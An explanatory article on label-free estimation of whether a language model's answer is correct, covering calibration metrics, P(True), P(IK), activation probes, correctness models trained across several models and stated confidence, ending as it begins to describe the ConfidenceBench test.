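# Estimating whether a language model's answer is correct without an answer key

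## What can be estimated when the right answer is unknown

A large language model's response reads much the same whether it is right or wrong. Often a user can check it by looking up the fact or running the code. For some questions, though, nobody has the correct answer or finding it is impractical, so the user must judge from indirect evidence how far to trust the response. Researchers in statistics and machine learning have developed several ways to estimate the probability that a response is correct. They use "ground truth" to mean the correct answer to a question or a trusted verdict on a response, and "label" to mean a recorded verdict, correct or incorrect, on one response. A label-free estimate uses no labels for the questions at hand.

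For *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 questions of this kind from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, each unanswered for at least two years. One of the most popular, according to UQ's *About Unsolved Questions*, asks for the largest possible volume of a polyhedron whose edge lengths add up to one. If a model names a solid, computes its volume and argues that no other solid has a larger volume, there is no answer key to help determine whether the argument is sound or a plausible guess written up as a proof.

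### Three quantities

"How likely is the model to be right?" can ask for three different numbers.

Once a model has written a response, that response is either right or wrong. The probability that it is correct expresses what an observer can infer from the available evidence, so two observers with different evidence can reasonably assign different probabilities.

The model's success rate on the question is the probability that a response it generates will be correct. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) treats each response as a toss of a weighted coin, with the success rate as the coin's weight, and estimates that rate as c/m, where c is the number of correct responses in a sample of m. The rate also depends on what else the prompt contains. In *Each Insufficient in Its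 Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) measured it for the same medical cases with different parts of the patient's record included. They needed the correct diagnosis to do this, and they note that it isn't available when the decision has to be made.

Average accuracy is the mean of a model's success rates over a set of questions. If a model succeeds 90% of the time on each of five questions and 10% of the time on each of five others, its average accuracy is 50%, even though its success rate isn't close to 50% on any of them.

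A model's success rate on a question is different from the correctness of a single response. Suppose a model answers a question with options A to D twenty times, choosing B fourteen times and C six times. Anyone can count these answers without an answer key, but the success rate depends on which option is correct. It is 70% if B is correct, 30% if C is correct and zero otherwise. If B is correct, a reader who received C has a wrong answer even though the success rate is 70%.

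Agreement among samples is some evidence that an answer is correct, but all the samples can agree on a wrong answer. *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that produce text by refining a whole passage in steps. Overall, answers were more often right when they were concentrated across repeated runs. But on 78 questions, 4.9% of the questions sampled, the answers were highly concentrated and wrong, and on 77 of these all 20 runs agreed.

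Average accuracy can also rise while accuracy falls on most of the questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) gave 198 graduate-level science questions to the small model Qwen2.5-7B and took a majority vote over 64 responses to each. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9%. But on 56.6% of the questions, it made a right answer less likely than with a single response, because the model's most common answer was wrong and voting made that answer more likely to be chosen.

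### The correctness margin and the top-two gap

Many label-free estimates start from the scores a model gives to competing answers. On a multiple-choice question, software can read the probability of each option letter as the model's next word. Say these are 0.05 for A, 0.70 for B, 0.20 for C and 0.05 for D. The correctness margin is the score of the correct answer minus the score of the strongest wrong one. With s(a) for the score of answer a and y for the correct answer:

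margin = s(y) − max s(a), taken over all a ≠ y

The top-two gap is the difference between the two highest scores, whichever answers they belong to.

| Correct answer | Correctness margin | Top-two gap |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.70 − 0.20 = +0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.20 − 0.70 = −0.50 | 0.50 |
| A or D | 0.05 − 0.70 = −0.65 | 0.50 |

The margin is positive when the model's preferred answer is correct and negative when it is wrong. *On Generalizing the C-Bound to the Multiclass and Multi-label Settings* (2015) credits the multiclass version to Breiman, who proposed it for random forests, in which many decision trees vote on a classification. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) applies the same subtraction to language models answering factual questions.

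All three rows of the table describe the same output. Without the answer key, we can see only the last column. If the preferred answer is right, the margin equals the gap. If it is wrong, the correct answer ranks second at best, so the margin is minus the gap or lower. A large gap means the margin is far from zero, but it doesn't show whether the margin is positive or negative.

Confident errors of this sort are common in small models. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) examined the option probabilities of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,816 English medical exam questions. The model put more than 0.99 on one option for 68.9% of the questions, and it was right on 65.6% of those. It was wrong on the remaining 670 or so, each with a gap above 0.98 and a margin below −0.98.

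The gap is still less informative when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Bahuguna found that even in responses that contradicted the model's own most common answer to the same question, the median gap was at least 20.4 in natural-log units, which makes the chosen letter about 700 million times as probable as the runner-up. This is probably because written reasoning that has already named an answer strongly biases the probability of the final letter, as Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) remark in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*.

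Without an answer key, an estimator has to rely on other evidence. The model itself can supply a probability that a particular proposed answer is correct, or a probability that it will answer the question correctly, before any answer is proposed. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) calls the first P(True) and the second P(IK), for "I know". Repeated samples show how often the model gives the same answer. Answers from other models show whether the answer is peculiar to one system, as long as the systems do not share their mistakes. A judge model, which is a language model prompted to grade responses, can check the reply and pass or reject it.

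### Measuring how good an estimate is

Estimates are calibrated if stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that answers given a 70% chance of being right are right 70% of the time. A model that is right on 70 of 100 questions and says 70% every time is perfectly calibrated, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) observe in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. But its estimates don't help decide which answers to check, because the 30 wrong answers have the same stated probability as the 70 right ones. The model lacks discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones.

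Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence. It takes the difference between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, then averages the differences, weighted by bin size. If a model gets 48 of 60 answers right at 90% confidence and 22 of 40 right at 60% confidence, the differences are 10 and 5 points, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The result depends on how the bins are chosen. Mariya used 15 bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues used 10 bins with equal numbers of predictions, so ECE figures from different papers are only roughly comparable.

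The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. An answer given 90% adds 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. Lower is better, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. (Mariya uses a variant that sums over all the options, on which a uniform guess among four scores 0.75.)

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. If three right answers score 90%, 80% and 60% and one wrong answer scores 70%, the right answer scores higher in two of the three pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

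The measures come apart for three imaginary models, each right on 70 of 100 questions:

| Stated confidence | ECE (ten equal bins) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 50% on the other 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 99% on all 70 right answers, 98% on all 30 wrong ones | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

The model in the bottom row is badly overconfident. A user could still catch all of its errors by setting a confidence threshold between 98% and 99%, but would need labels to know where to set it.

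Results close to the top row occur in practice. Mariya tested Jais-adapted-7B-chat, a model adapted to Arabic, on 4,927 Arabic medical questions. It was right on 30.8% of them, with an average confidence of 61.8%. Mariya then divided the model's log-scores by a constant, fitted on half of the questions with the answer key, and ECE on the other half fell from 0.308 to 0.042. But 98% of the rescaled confidences were in two bins around 27% to 35%, near the model's overall accuracy, and the top-two gap had an AUROC of only 0.579. Qwen's gap on the English questions had a higher AUROC, 0.734. Developers seldom publish such figures for their own models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

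Judges that only pass or reject answers need other measures. The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that a judge passes, and the false positive rate is the share of incorrect answers that it passes. Nie and colleagues tested their judges, which they call validators, on 500 model answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions with known answers. Only 65 of the model answers were right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a plain prompt passed 59 of the right answers (91%) and 386 of the 435 wrong ones (89%), so a pass from it carried almost no information. The most precise validator, which combined several checks and required two models to agree, passed 16 of the right answers (25%) and 24 of the wrong ones (5.5%).

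This stricter validator agreed with the answer key on 85.4% of the 500 answers, but rejecting all of them would have agreed on 87%. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement by subtracting it from the observed agreement and dividing the result by one minus the chance agreement. The validator passed 8% of the answers and 13% were right, so grading at random at those rates would match the key on 0.08 × 0.13 + 0.92 × 0.87, or 81.1%, of them. Kappa is then (0.854 − 0.811) / (1 − 0.811), or about 0.23, compared with zero for rejecting every answer.

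### Testing on known answers, using on unknown ones

Every measure in the last few paragraphs needs an answer key, so researchers test estimates on questions whose answers they know. Users then apply the estimates to questions whose answers they don't know, which are often harder. Nie and colleagues tried to address this difference by repeating their test on 30 Stack Exchange questions with known answers, and the validators' accuracy followed a similar pattern. This is encouraging, but the sample was small and included only questions that somebody had managed to answer.

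Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that there is no general way to estimate accuracy on unlabelled questions. Even complete knowledge of the labelled questions and the full distribution of the unlabelled ones does not determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the unlabelled questions. That requires an assumption strong enough to determine how correct answers relate to the new questions. For example, if one possible answer key makes all of a model's replies right and another makes them all wrong, a label-free method has the same inputs in both cases and must return the same estimate.

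Accuracy can be estimated well under a suitable assumption. Garg and colleagues propose using labelled data to choose a confidence threshold so that the share of answers above it equals the model's accuracy on that data. If the model gets 80% of the labelled examples right and 80% of its confidences exceed 0.62, the threshold is 0.62. If only 55% of its confidences on new data exceed 0.62, its estimated accuracy there is 55%. The method's estimates were two to four times closer to the true accuracy than those of earlier methods on image and text classification benchmarks.

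The method assumes that confidence relates to correctness in the same way on both sets, which may not be true for language models. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) found that the link between an answer's probability and its correctness varies in strength across datasets and sometimes reverses. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, models that had not been trained to act as assistants often gave higher probabilities to their incorrect answers than to their correct ones.

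A judge's pass is also weaker evidence that an answer is right when the questions are harder, even if the judge performs exactly as before. On Humanity's Last Exam, 13% of all the answers were right, compared with 40% of those the strict validator passed. If only 2% of the answers had been right and the validator's true and false positive rates had stayed the same, only about 8% of the answers it passed would have been right. Of the 500 unsolved questions, 144 had at least one model answer that passed validation. People checked 91 of these and confirmed a correct answer to 10. Because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right, the checked cases lean towards wrong answers, and the true share of correct ones may be higher.

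The error in stated confidence also changes with difficulty. Michael and colleagues asked eleven models released in 2024 and 2025 to guess a person's age at death from sex and current age, and to give the probability that the guess would fall within a set number of years. United States life tables supplied the true probabilities. The models' stated probabilities averaged 34.2% for a guess within one year, when the true figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for a guess within twenty years, when the true figure was 92.0%. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were much better calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150 for the rest. For the group as a whole, a correction based only on the twenty-year results would raise the stated probabilities, even though those for the one-year window were already more than three times the true value.

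## Anthropic's 2022 tests of models judging their own answers

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a language model can estimate the probability that an answer is correct. They used models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Nearly all their results concern base models, which are trained only to predict the next piece of text. The models behind today's chatbots are trained further to act as assistants, which changes the results.

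### Probabilities of lettered options

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To measure the probability of each answer to a question, Kadavath and colleagues wrote a prompt that gave the question, listed the candidate answers as (A), (B), (C) and so on, and ended with "Answer:". They then read the probability of each letter as the next token.

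The format matters because the same answer can be worded in many ways. If the prompt asks for the first president of the United States, the model divides its probability among "Washington", "George Washington" and longer versions, so none of these figures is the total probability that it names Washington. Answering with the letter of a listed option avoids this problem, because each letter is short and the prompt lists all the candidates before the model picks one. Calibration was poorer in the default format of BIG Bench, a large collection of test tasks, where the model has to write out the chosen answer in full.

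When the answer options were lettered, the largest model was well calibrated on BIG Bench, on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects) and even on TruthfulQA, which uses questions that invite popular misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt began with five worked examples. Across the BIG Bench tasks, calibration had no noticeable relation to accuracy, so a model could be well calibrated on a task even if it answered many of the questions wrong.

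But a model can achieve all this by comparing the listed options, even if it can't tell whether any of them is correct. Kadavath and colleagues therefore replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above". Where the last option had been correct, the model now had to reject every other answer. Accuracy on MMLU fell sharply, and calibration was much worse for the new option than for the one it replaced. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and neither five nor twenty worked examples removed this bias.

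This is a serious limitation when nobody knows the answer, because the options may not include it. A probability of 90% on option B may mean only that the model rates B much higher than A, C and D.

Asking about one answer at a time worked better. For each question, the researchers took the correct answer and one random wrong answer, and asked the models whether each was true or false. The largest model was also well calibrated on this task, except at probabilities near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

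### P(True)

P(True) is measured by asking the model the same true-or-false question about an answer it wrote itself. Suppose the question is "Who was the third president of the United States?" and the model's sampled answer is "James Monroe". A second prompt repeats the question, gives "James Monroe" as the proposed answer, and asks whether this is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to (A).

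Kadavath and colleagues tested this on trivia questions, arithmetic, school mathematics problems, programming tasks and Lambada, a test of completing passages from stories. Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Judging its own answers is harder for a model than judging answers supplied by a test, because its wrong answers are ones it gave enough probability to generate. Consistent with this, models of every size separated right answers from wrong ones more easily when smaller models had written them.

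Two changes to the prompt helped. One was to show the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them. In the presidential example, the list contains James Monroe, John Adams, George Washington and two instances of the correct answer, Thomas Jefferson. The model can then compare Monroe with the other answers and consider which answers recur. This considerably improved the estimates for short answers, but helped less with programs and written-out solutions to mathematics problems.

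The other change was to add twenty worked examples, each with a question, a proposed answer and a verdict. These mainly improved calibration and did little for AUROC. The two changes together gave the best Brier scores. Answers the model then gave a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than its answers overall, and the difference grew with model size.

However, the worked examples require labels, because each includes a verdict on whether an answer is correct. The researchers drew them at random from the same test as the question being asked. To get the well-calibrated version of P(True) on a new kind of question, someone must first grade about twenty answers to similar questions. Even the general-purpose prompt that the researchers wrote for use without such examples contained six graded answers.

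### P(IK)

P(IK) is a forecast of the model's success rate on a question before it has written an answer. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to produce it. For each trivia question, the model wrote 30 answers, and a program compared each with the answer key. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training data got 20 copies of the question marked "I know" and 10 marked "I don't know". The researchers gave the model an extra output that produces one number, p, at the end of the question, and adjusted the whole model to reduce this loss:

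loss = −20 log p − 10 log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest at p = 20/30, so training pushes the output towards the success rate. A high success rate doesn't always reflect knowledge. A model asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100 would be right about three times in four if it picked a number at random, an example Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans.

After training on trivia, the largest model gave very well calibrated P(IK) values on new trivia questions. The researchers then tested this model on other tasks and compared it with a version also trained on arithmetic, Lambada and Python programming. Neither version was trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

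| Test task | AUROC: trained on trivia only | AUROC: trained on four tasks | Brier score: trained on trivia only | Brier score: trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

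The trivia-only version ranked arithmetic questions very well, with a higher AUROC than on trivia. But its probabilities were far off, since training on arithmetic cut the Brier score from 0.194 to 0.042. On Lambada it gave low scores to everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by assigning 50% to every question. It was mostly underconfident on new tasks, but the version with broader training was overconfident on GSM8K, so users can't assume that P(IK) will err in a particular direction on a new kind of question.

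P(IK) responded sensibly to information in the prompt. The largest model's P(IK) was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. Putting a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78%. Hints for solving GSM8K problems also raised P(IK). Hints that led to a wrong answer produced lower scores than good hints, but still misled the predictor somewhat.

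### What post-training did to these probabilities

Companies turn a base model into an assistant through post-training. This usually includes fine-tuning on example conversations and then reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested RLHF versions of their own models and found them badly calibrated. Dividing the log-scores by 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. For example, the division changes probabilities of 99% and 1% for two options to 86% and 14%. They warned that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways that dividing by a single constant could not fix.

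OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 became a standard citation for the same effect, and researchers have since measured it in models whose base and assistant versions are both public. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the two versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, using the probabilities of the option letters, as in the 2022 tests. On average, the assistant versions in their usual chat format were more accurate than the base versions, 72.9% against 68.1%, but ECE rose from 0.062 to 0.220. The increase varied widely between models, from 0.057 to 0.109 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and from 0.062 to 0.421 for the smallest Gemma.

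The chat format accounts for only a small part of this. When the researchers gave the assistant versions the same plain prompt as the base models, average ECE was still 0.193.

P(True) was also less well calibrated for the assistants than for the base models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options of each question, so a quarter of the proposed answers were correct. Average ECE was 0.096 for the base models and 0.288 for the assistants in chat format. The smallest Gemma had an ECE of 0.655, not far below the 0.75 that a model would get by calling every option true with complete certainty.

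Part of the overconfidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. The 2022 models had no explicit way to distinguish their own text from anyone else's, but a chat format marks each turn as the user's or the assistant's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in one turn or the other and then asked for P(True). On average, P(True) was 15.8 percentage points higher and ECE was 0.098 higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn. Presenting a model's answer as if the user had proposed it is therefore an easy partial remedy that needs no labels.

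*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why base models are calibrated. Suppose a model puts 70% on its preferred answer for a group of questions and is right on 60% of them. Pretraining penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual text. If we count only whether the preferred answer is right, the average penalty is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or about 0.696. Lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce the penalty to about 0.673. Pretraining should find this easy improvement, provided the model can tell from the question alone how likely it is to give each answer.

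Reinforcement learning rewards good responses and has no such penalty, so nothing in it keeps the model's probabilities calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on three versions of Mistral-7B, measuring confidence as the share of 50 sampled answers that agreed in meaning. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example conversations, with the same penalty as in pretraining, were better calibrated than a version further trained on preferences between responses.

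The explanation also implies that a model should be less well calibrated when it reasons in writing, because it can't predict its answer before it finishes reasoning. Base models were indeed calibrated on mathematics problems when they answered immediately, but poorly calibrated when they reasoned first. With reasoning, they were underconfident on GSM8K, where the most common answer was almost always right even though many samples disagreed with it. Calibration results for direct answers may therefore be a poor guide to the calibration of current reasoning models.

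### P(True) in six languages

In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) tested P(True) on ten assistant models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They varied the language of the question, the language requested for the answer and the language of the instruction asking whether the answer is true, using English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi for each. They kept the answer fixed while changing the language of the final instruction, so any difference in P(True) came from that change alone.

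| Test | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about particular cultures | 0.511 | 0.799 | 0.270 | 0.274 |
| MMLU in translation | 0.523 | 0.691 | 0.369 | 0.377 |
| Trivia | 0.316 | 0.822 | 0.287 | 0.287 |

P(True) ranked answers fairly well on two of the three tests, but its Brier scores were worse than the 0.25 that a constant estimate of 50% would have produced on each.

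Changing the language of the final instruction changed average AUROC by at most 0.02 and ECE by up to 0.04. ECE was lowest with French instructions on every test and highest with Korean or Chinese ones. P(True) for a single answer could change much more. One correct answer in French had a P(True) of 1.00 with English or French instructions and less than 0.001 with Chinese or Hindi ones. When the answer was in the same language as the question or the instruction, AUROC was about 0.02 to 0.03 higher on the culture and trivia questions, but calibration did not improve.

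The study covers only small models and one way of reading P(True), with the words "True" and "False" always in English. Within those limits, its results suggest that a threshold chosen with English prompts should be checked before it is used in another language.

### Classifiers on internal activations

P(IK) requires retraining the model. A later method derived from it, the probe, takes less compute and leaves the model unchanged. While a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these activations to predict whether the model's answer will be right. It is trained on questions for which someone has already marked the model's answers right or wrong, and can then be used on questions without such labels.

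Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used one of the simplest kinds. They recorded the activations at the last token of each trivia question, before the model had written anything. They averaged these over the questions that the model went on to answer correctly, and separately over those it got wrong. With w for the difference between the two averages and μ for their midpoint, a new question with activations h gets the score

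score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

which measures how far h lies towards the "correct" side. For comparison, they trained another classifier on a numerical summary of the question's text, which contains nothing specific to the model. Both learned from trivia only. The AUROCs for Mistral 7B were:

| Test questions | Probe on activations | Classifier on question text |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.796 | 0.846 |
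| Birth years of notable people | 0.760 | 0.673 |
| Countries of cities | 0.880 | 0.710 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.645 | 0.638 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.782 | 0.493 |
| GSM8K | 0.579 | 0.559 |

The text classifier did better on trivia for five of the six models in the study, and the probe usually did better on other subjects. This suggests that the activations carry some information about what the model can answer, beyond the topic of the question. But no method predicted success on GSM8K well. The probes' AUROCs there were between 0.50 and 0.60, so the trivia signal hardly extended to multi-step reasoning problems.

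About 160 labelled questions were enough to get a robust result from the probes, and training on 2,560 worked as well as training on the full set of 48,540. The subjects the questions cover matter more than their number. Probes trained on one narrow subject sometimes failed on others, probably because they relied on cues peculiar to that subject.

Later methods do more with the activations and produce usable probabilities as well as rankings. In *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025) shift the activations behind each token of an answer in five steps, each making that token less likely. A classifier then predicts correctness from how the model's output probabilities change. An answer that withstands a larger shift is more likely to be right. The classifier was trained on a broad collection of other question sets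 and tested on MMLU, with four models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, its ECE was about 0.06 and its AUROC between 0.77 and 0.83. When the models answered without options, ECE was still below 0.09, but AUROC was only 0.66 to 0.71. This is much better calibration on unfamiliar questions than P(IK) achieved in 2022, although exam questions are closer to the classifier's training questions than programming is to trivia.

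A model's success is harder for a probe to predict when the model reasons for longer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that for GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, a linear probe on the prompt's activations predicted success with an AUROC of only 0.64 when the model reasoned at length. A small neural network reached 0.76 from the same activations, so they contained some information that the linear probe missed.

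Once the model has begun to write, a probe should also be compared with methods that use only the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined answers that had not yet stated a result after 48 tokens. A probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.641 for a classifier based on the words so far, but it did not beat a language model fine-tuned to read the same words. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that, for generated answers, ten simple features of the visible text did at least as well as probes. A probe's high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model has hidden knowledge of its own errors.

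### Whether a model predicts its own errors better than another model can

A model's P(IK), its estimate of the probability that it will answer correctly, may reflect how hard a question is for any model rather than what that particular model knows. Kadavath and colleagues tested this on two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same design but different training text. On 650 trivia questions that only A answered correctly, the average P(IK) was 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On 826 that only B answered correctly, it was 0.408 for A and 0.477 for B. Each model's average was higher on the questions that it alone answered correctly, but only by 5.5 percentage points for A and 6.8 for B.

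Anthropic also trained each model to predict the other's results. B predicted its own successes better than A predicted them, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846. The two models predicted A's successes equally well, each with an AUROC of 0.863.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with probes on three newer models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. To predict whether Qwen would answer a question correctly, for instance, they trained one probe on Qwen's activations and another on Llama's. Over whole test sets, probes trained on a model's own activations predicted its correctness little or no better than the best probe trained on another model's. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, so whatever predicts one model's success will mostly predict the other's too.

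The researchers then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these questions, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, in every combination they tried, but none in mathematics. They suggest that factual success depends on what a particular model has memorised. The advantage has limited practical use because identifying the questions that only one of the two models gets right requires an answer key.

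In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2026, first appeared in 2025), Xiao, Patil and colleagues fine-tuned two much larger models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict their own and each other's results on MMLU. When the predictor could see the answer, Qwen predicted both models' results better, which the researchers attributed to its greater knowledge of the subjects. When the predictor could see only the question, neither model had an advantage in predicting its own results. Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

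This second comparison is weaker than it looks because Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that always predicted "right" would have scored about as well as either model. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, guard against this by subtracting the score of a rule that uses only a model's overall rates. They trained three families of open models to predict their own behaviour, and the predictions improved, but tests across models suggest that the gains don't require special access to a model's own workings.

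### Generalized Correctness Models

If self-knowledge adds so little, one predictor can judge answers from many models. Xiao and colleagues collected eight models' answers to MMLU questions and had a judge with the answer key mark each one. They then fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the marked answers from all eight. This Generalized Correctness Model (GCM) takes a question, the name of the model that answered and its full response, and estimates the probability that the response is correct.

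| Model whose answers were assessed | P(True): AUROC | ECE | Predictor trained on that model alone: AUROC | ECE | GCM: AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.807 | 0.219 | 0.857 | 0.017 | 0.890 | 0.023 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.707 | 0.197 | 0.811 | 0.037 | 0.865 | 0.029 |

The GCM ranked answers better than predictors trained only on the model in question. For Llama3-70B, a model almost nine times the GCM's size, the GCM had an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.584 for P(True).

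Xiao and colleagues removed parts of the input to find out where the accuracy came from. The question alone gave some information, because models tend to fail on the same kinds of question. Adding the chosen option raised the GCM's accuracy by about seven percentage points, because the GCM could use its own knowledge of the subject. Adding the full wording of the response raised accuracy further. A GCM thus partly judges the answer itself, but on a question where Qwen3-8B has no relevant knowledge, it can use only the type of question and the wording.

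The GCM transferred well to new models. For Phi-3-mini, which was not among the eight, its AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record. For Qwen3-32B, the two AUROCs were nearly equal.

The GCM, like P(IK), did worse on new kinds of questions. When trained on MMLU and tested on trivia, it ranked answers as well as a predictor trained on trivia (AUROC 0.896 against 0.895), but its expected calibration error (ECE) was higher, at 0.105 against 0.023. The researchers used 5% of the trivia data, roughly 700 graded answers, to fit a curve that maps the GCM's probabilities to the observed frequencies of correct answers. This reduced ECE to 0.031 and left the AUROC unchanged.

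## Frontier models stating their confidence as a percentage

Users of a commercial chatbot usually can't see its token probabilities or activations, but they can ask how sure it is. Stated confidence is a probability that the model writes as text, such as "85%". It needs only one response and works with any model, including an agent that has just finished a longer task.

Researchers ask models for their confidence in different ways. For ConfidenceBench, a test of stated confidence, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (July 2026) add an instruction to each four-option question. They ask for a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100, and explain that 100 means complete certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the options. Other researchers ask for the number in a second message, or have the model choose a phrase such as "almost certain", which they convert into a probability.

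### Why the written number differs from token probabilities

Lin, Hilton and Evans point out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (2022) that a stated confidence such as "I am 90% sure" applies to the claim itself, whereas a token probability applies to one wording of an answer.

Token probabilities also depend on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept the answers and stated confidences of five open models fixed and measured the answers' token probabilities after different prompts. After the bare question, the average token score was 0.149, with an AUROC of 0.568. After the prompt that had originally produced the answers, which also requested a confidence, the average was 0.732 and the AUROC 0.757. The stated confidences had an AUROC of 0.702, so the prompt used to measure token probabilities can determine whether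 token probability or stated confidence ranks answers better.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied how Google's Gemma 3 27B produces its stated confidence. They took the activations at the line break just after an answer that the model had rated with low confidence, and inserted them at the same point after an answer it had rated with high confidence. This lowered the stated confidence, although the question and answer were unchanged. The opposite swap raised it. Information about confidence is therefore already present before the model reaches the request for a rating. These activations also explained much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not, so stated confidence reflects more than those probabilities.

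Writing out a single number discards some information. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B wrote one of just five values 92% of the time. The probabilities the model gives to each possible digit contain more detail. Suppose a model writes "95", but gave the first digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, and the second a 60% chance of being 5 and a 40% chance of being 0. The expected value is 10 × 8.7 + 3, or 90. In the same paper, using expected values reduced the share of the five most common values to 1%, but raised AUROC, which measures how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones, by only 0.009.

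Early results on stated confidence were encouraging. In 2022, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to write a confidence next to its answers to arithmetic questions. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, without such training, could often state better-calibrated probabilities than those estimated from repeated samples. On trivia questions, ChatGPT's stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.068, against 0.140 for the sampled probabilities. Asking ChatGPT for four guesses with a probability for each reduced its ECE on science questions from 0.234 to 0.065. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that stated confidence was often too high, though calibration tended to improve in more capable models.

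### ConfidenceBench

ConfidenceBench tests 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions. The first author wrote the questions without help from a language model, and the researchers keep them private so that they don't end up in training data. There are 50 questions in each of four categories:

- Spatial reasoning: where is a marble after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug upside down onto a table?
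- High-precision mathematics: what is the third decimal digit of √867 times √456, to the nearest integer?
- Word lookup: which word comes fifth in a given chapter of a Harry Potter novel?
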